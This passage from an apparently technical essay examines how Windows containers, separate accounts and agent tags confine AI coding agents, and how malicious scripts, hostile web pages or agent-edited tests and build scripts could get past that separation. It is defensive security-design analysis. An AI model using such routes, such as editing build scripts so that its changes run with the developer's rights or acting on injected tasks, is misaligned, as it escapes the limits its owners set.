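| Process container on Windows | Files, network and desktop access, as far as the policy restricts them | Account and session | Uses AppContainer, which Microsoft defends in one direction |
| Process container on macOS or Linux | Files and network, as far as the policy restricts them | Account and session | Depends on Apple's or Linux's kernel, outside Microsoft's criteria for Windows |
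| Session container | Account, desktop, clipboard and input devices | Windows kernel and any folders the user grants | Uses the user and session boundaries, which Microsoft defends |
| WSL container | A Linux system with its own kernel | Folders and connections that the policy allows | Unclear for WSL containers as such |
| Micro-VM | Kernel and virtual hardware | Physical machine and any folders the policy allows | Experimental in October 2026 |

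A process container's policy can be unsafe even when the mechanism enforcing it is defended. If a developer lets the container write to the whole home folder, AppContainer will allow those writes, and Microsoft would have nothing to fix.

Support also varies between agents. Antipov lists OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and several others as supporting MXC at release, with Claude Code to follow, and notes that a product may not use every kind of container. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* describes the sandbox in GitHub Copilot's app as an option the user turns on for a project. An employer therefore can't assume that a listed agent is running in a container.

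### Tags for agents in the user's session

Many developers will want the agent to stay where their tools and settings are. For them, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session while its processes and tokens "can be tagged for attribution". The tag would distinguish the agent without a change of account.

How much the tag can prove depends on details missing from the page: whether child processes inherit the tag, who may set or remove it, and whether Windows takes it into account when a program asks for access. Inheritance determines whether the tag covers the shells and scripts that do most of a coding agent's work. Windows programs normally pass their access token to the programs they start, so a tag in the token would probably spread to child processes, but a tag attached only to the process might not. In either case, a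 job that the agent schedules for later could run without the tag, because a system service starts it.

If any program under the account can add or remove the tag, a malicious script can pass for an agent by adding it or for the person by removing it. Passing for the person is worse when agents have fewer rights than the person. Microsoft could prevent both by letting only a privileged part of Windows change the tag. That part would still need a reliable way to recognise the agent. A code signature is the obvious candidate, but for a script it usually identifies the interpreter, not the script itself.

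The wording suggests that the tag is for record-keeping. Microsoft lists limits on files, network connections and company services separately, and the containers can already impose some of those limits without a tag.

Its effect on access may come through Microsoft Entra, the service that many companies use for sign-in. Entra can already mark agents in the tokens it issues for cloud services, which are different from the access tokens inside Windows. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, one field identifies the agent making the request and another identifies whose access it is using. A company can apply different access rules to agents on that basis. If Windows obtained such a token whenever a tagged process signed in to a company service, the service could refuse the agent something it allows the employee.

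That connection had not shipped when MXC became generally available. Microsoft said in its announcement that Windows would "soon" enable Entra to help tell agent activity from user activity. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026), published the next day, also lists the identity controls in Entra and Agent 365 (Microsoft's product for managing agents) among the features still to come. Microsoft had shipped the separate account in a session container, so a company that needed to distinguish an agent from its user on Windows at that point had to move the agent out of the user's session or rely on the endpoint security products it already had.

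### What a coding agent needs back

An agent with an empty account and no network connection is very safe, but it can't do useful work. The owner has to restore some access, and each grant weakens the separation. For example, a coding agent needs access to fix a web application, install the required packages and deploy the result.

The first grant is the repository, the folder with the project's code and its history. In a similar example from Microsoft, an agent may read and change a website's code but may only read the server's configuration. A container can easily enforce these limits, but an agent that can change code can indirectly use the rights of whoever later runs it. The agent can edit the tests, the build script and the settings that control what an editor runs. If the developer then starts the tests from an ordinary terminal, the agent's changes run under the developer's account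 and can read the developer's cloud key.

Reviewing the changes first helps, though people tend to read a build script less carefully than the feature they asked for. Running the tests inside the container as well is more reliable. The agent can also work in its own copy of the repository, with its work accepted only as proposed changes, as a team would do with an outside contributor. This also avoids the problems of two accounts sharing one folder, where new files belong to whichever account created them, the other account may be unable to edit them, and Git by default refuses to work in a repository that another user owns.

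The second grant is access to the package registry. The policy can allow connections to the registry and block other destinations, so a malicious install script has fewer places to send what it finds. But some public registries accept uploads at the same address as downloads, so a rule based on the address can't allow downloads while blocking uploads. A company can prevent these uploads by using an internal copy of the registry that only allows downloads. According to the personal notes, MXC can't filter connections by host on a Mac, so developers have to send traffic through a proxy, an intermediate program that filters it.

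The deployment key carries the most risk of the three. The container limits what the agent can do on the laptop, but the key works on the cloud provider's servers. If the key can change the live site, the agent can change the server's real configuration even when the local copy is read-only, so the key's own permissions have to be restricted. Other software in the container may also be able to use the key, including install scripts from packages the agent has just downloaded.

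In total:

agent's authority = its own account's rights + write access to the repository + access to the registry + whatever the key permits

For this task, the agent's combined access includes most of what an attacker would want from the project. It excludes the developer's email, browser sessions, SSH keys and other projects, so it is still much better than giving the agent access to the full account.

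The developer can reduce the risk by not granting all access at once. One container could install packages and run the tests without a key. A second could hold the key and deploy only versions the developer has reviewed. A credential broker outside the container could also attach the key to approved requests, so that nothing inside could copy it. According to Antipov, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which builds on MXC, adds its own credential management.

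Working out the right policy takes time, and people are tempted to allow too much when an agent keeps getting blocked. MXC has a learning mode, which blocks forbidden operations and records them, and a permissive mode, which records them but lets them through. According to Clubic, the reports are available only for process containers on Windows. They are useful with trusted software on harmless files, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent needed to do what it tried to do. If a hostile web page misled the agent during the trial, the report would also include what the agent tried to do as a result.

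### Who can still give the agent its instructions

Separation protects the user's files from the agent. A malicious script in the user's session runs outside the agent's environment, but it may be written to make the agent do something. Whether it succeeds depends on how the user gives the agent tasks, because the script can usually submit tasks the same way.

If the agent runs under a second Unix account, the developer needs a way to start it. If a rule lets the developer's account start the agent without a password, every program running under that account can start it too. If the system asks for a password, malicious code can capture it with a fake prompt. The developer could instead leave the agent running as a service that accepts tasks over a local connection. The service can check the sender's user ID, but this doesn't distinguish the developer's terminal from a script running under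 the developer's account, because both have ID 1000.

Microsoft's workspace has the same weakness. The app in which the person types a task runs in the person's session, and Microsoft describes such an app as a proxy between the user and the contained servers. A malicious script could presumably enter a task there with simulated clicks and keystrokes. Under Microsoft's principles for these features, administrators and system components get no special access to an agent, but the owner on whose behalf it acts does. People need that access to use their agents, but malicious code running as the owner gets it too.

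The workspace has some safeguards. Windows requires an administrator to turn on agent workspaces, the person can watch the agent and take over, and Copilot Actions may ask for approval before sensitive steps. An approval prompt helps only if the script can't answer it, and a user who has chosen to always allow access to the six folders won't see a prompt for those folders.

A process container gives an agent even less protection from the user's other programs, which can usually read the agent's files and memory, including any credential stored there. If the user controls whether the container is used, those programs may also be able to start the agent without it. Central management would help prevent this. Microsoft plans to let administrators impose restrictions on process containers through Intune, its device management service, regardless of what the app's developer permits. Clubic describes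 this feature as still to come.

Moving an agent to a virtual machine or cloud PC doesn't change who can give it instructions. If the developer sends tasks from a laptop without a further check, malicious code on that laptop may send them too. Resetting a cloud PC between uses removes altered settings and any malicious MCP server that someone has added, but it doesn't stop malicious code on the laptop from sending new tasks.

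A separate account still prevents the script from copying the agent's credentials or secretly changing its private settings. The script has to make a request instead, which the agent's account can log and which is still subject to the agent's limits. However, the script can still edit instruction files in a shared repository. To stop it from submitting tasks, the developer would have to authorise them from somewhere the script can't reach, such as a phone.

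### The five callers with a separate agent

Suppose the developer's strong cloud key stays in an ordinary file under the developer's account, and the agent has its own weaker key. The agent could run entirely inside a process container that excludes the file with the strong key, with the weaker key in the container's folder under the developer's account. Alternatively, the agent could run under a separate account and keep the weaker key there.

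| Caller | Agent in a process container | Agent under its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Person at a terminal | Strong key | Strong key |
| Signed agent | Weaker key | Weaker key |
| Script the agent started | Weaker key | Weaker key |
| Malicious install script, if the person installed the package | Both keys | Strong key |
| Malicious install script, if the agent installed the package | Weaker key | Weaker key |
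| Malicious script working through the agent | Can have the agent use the weaker key | Can have the agent use the weaker key |

A separate account or a container separates the person from the agent and its scripts, even when they all use the cloud provider's tool. File permissions or the container's policy are enough to do this, which a signature check or a list of agent names could not do reliably. Either arrangement works for an employer who wants agents to have weaker credentials than employees, and a separate account also provides a separate log.

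Giving the agent its own account does not distinguish the developer from the developer's other software. When the developer runs the malicious install script, it still has the developer's user ID and can read the strong key, so the attacker has little reason to involve the agent.

The developer could respond by installing every package under the agent's account. A malicious install script would then get only the weaker key, whether the developer or the agent had asked for the package. But packages also contain code that runs when the project does, so the developer would have to run the project under that account too.
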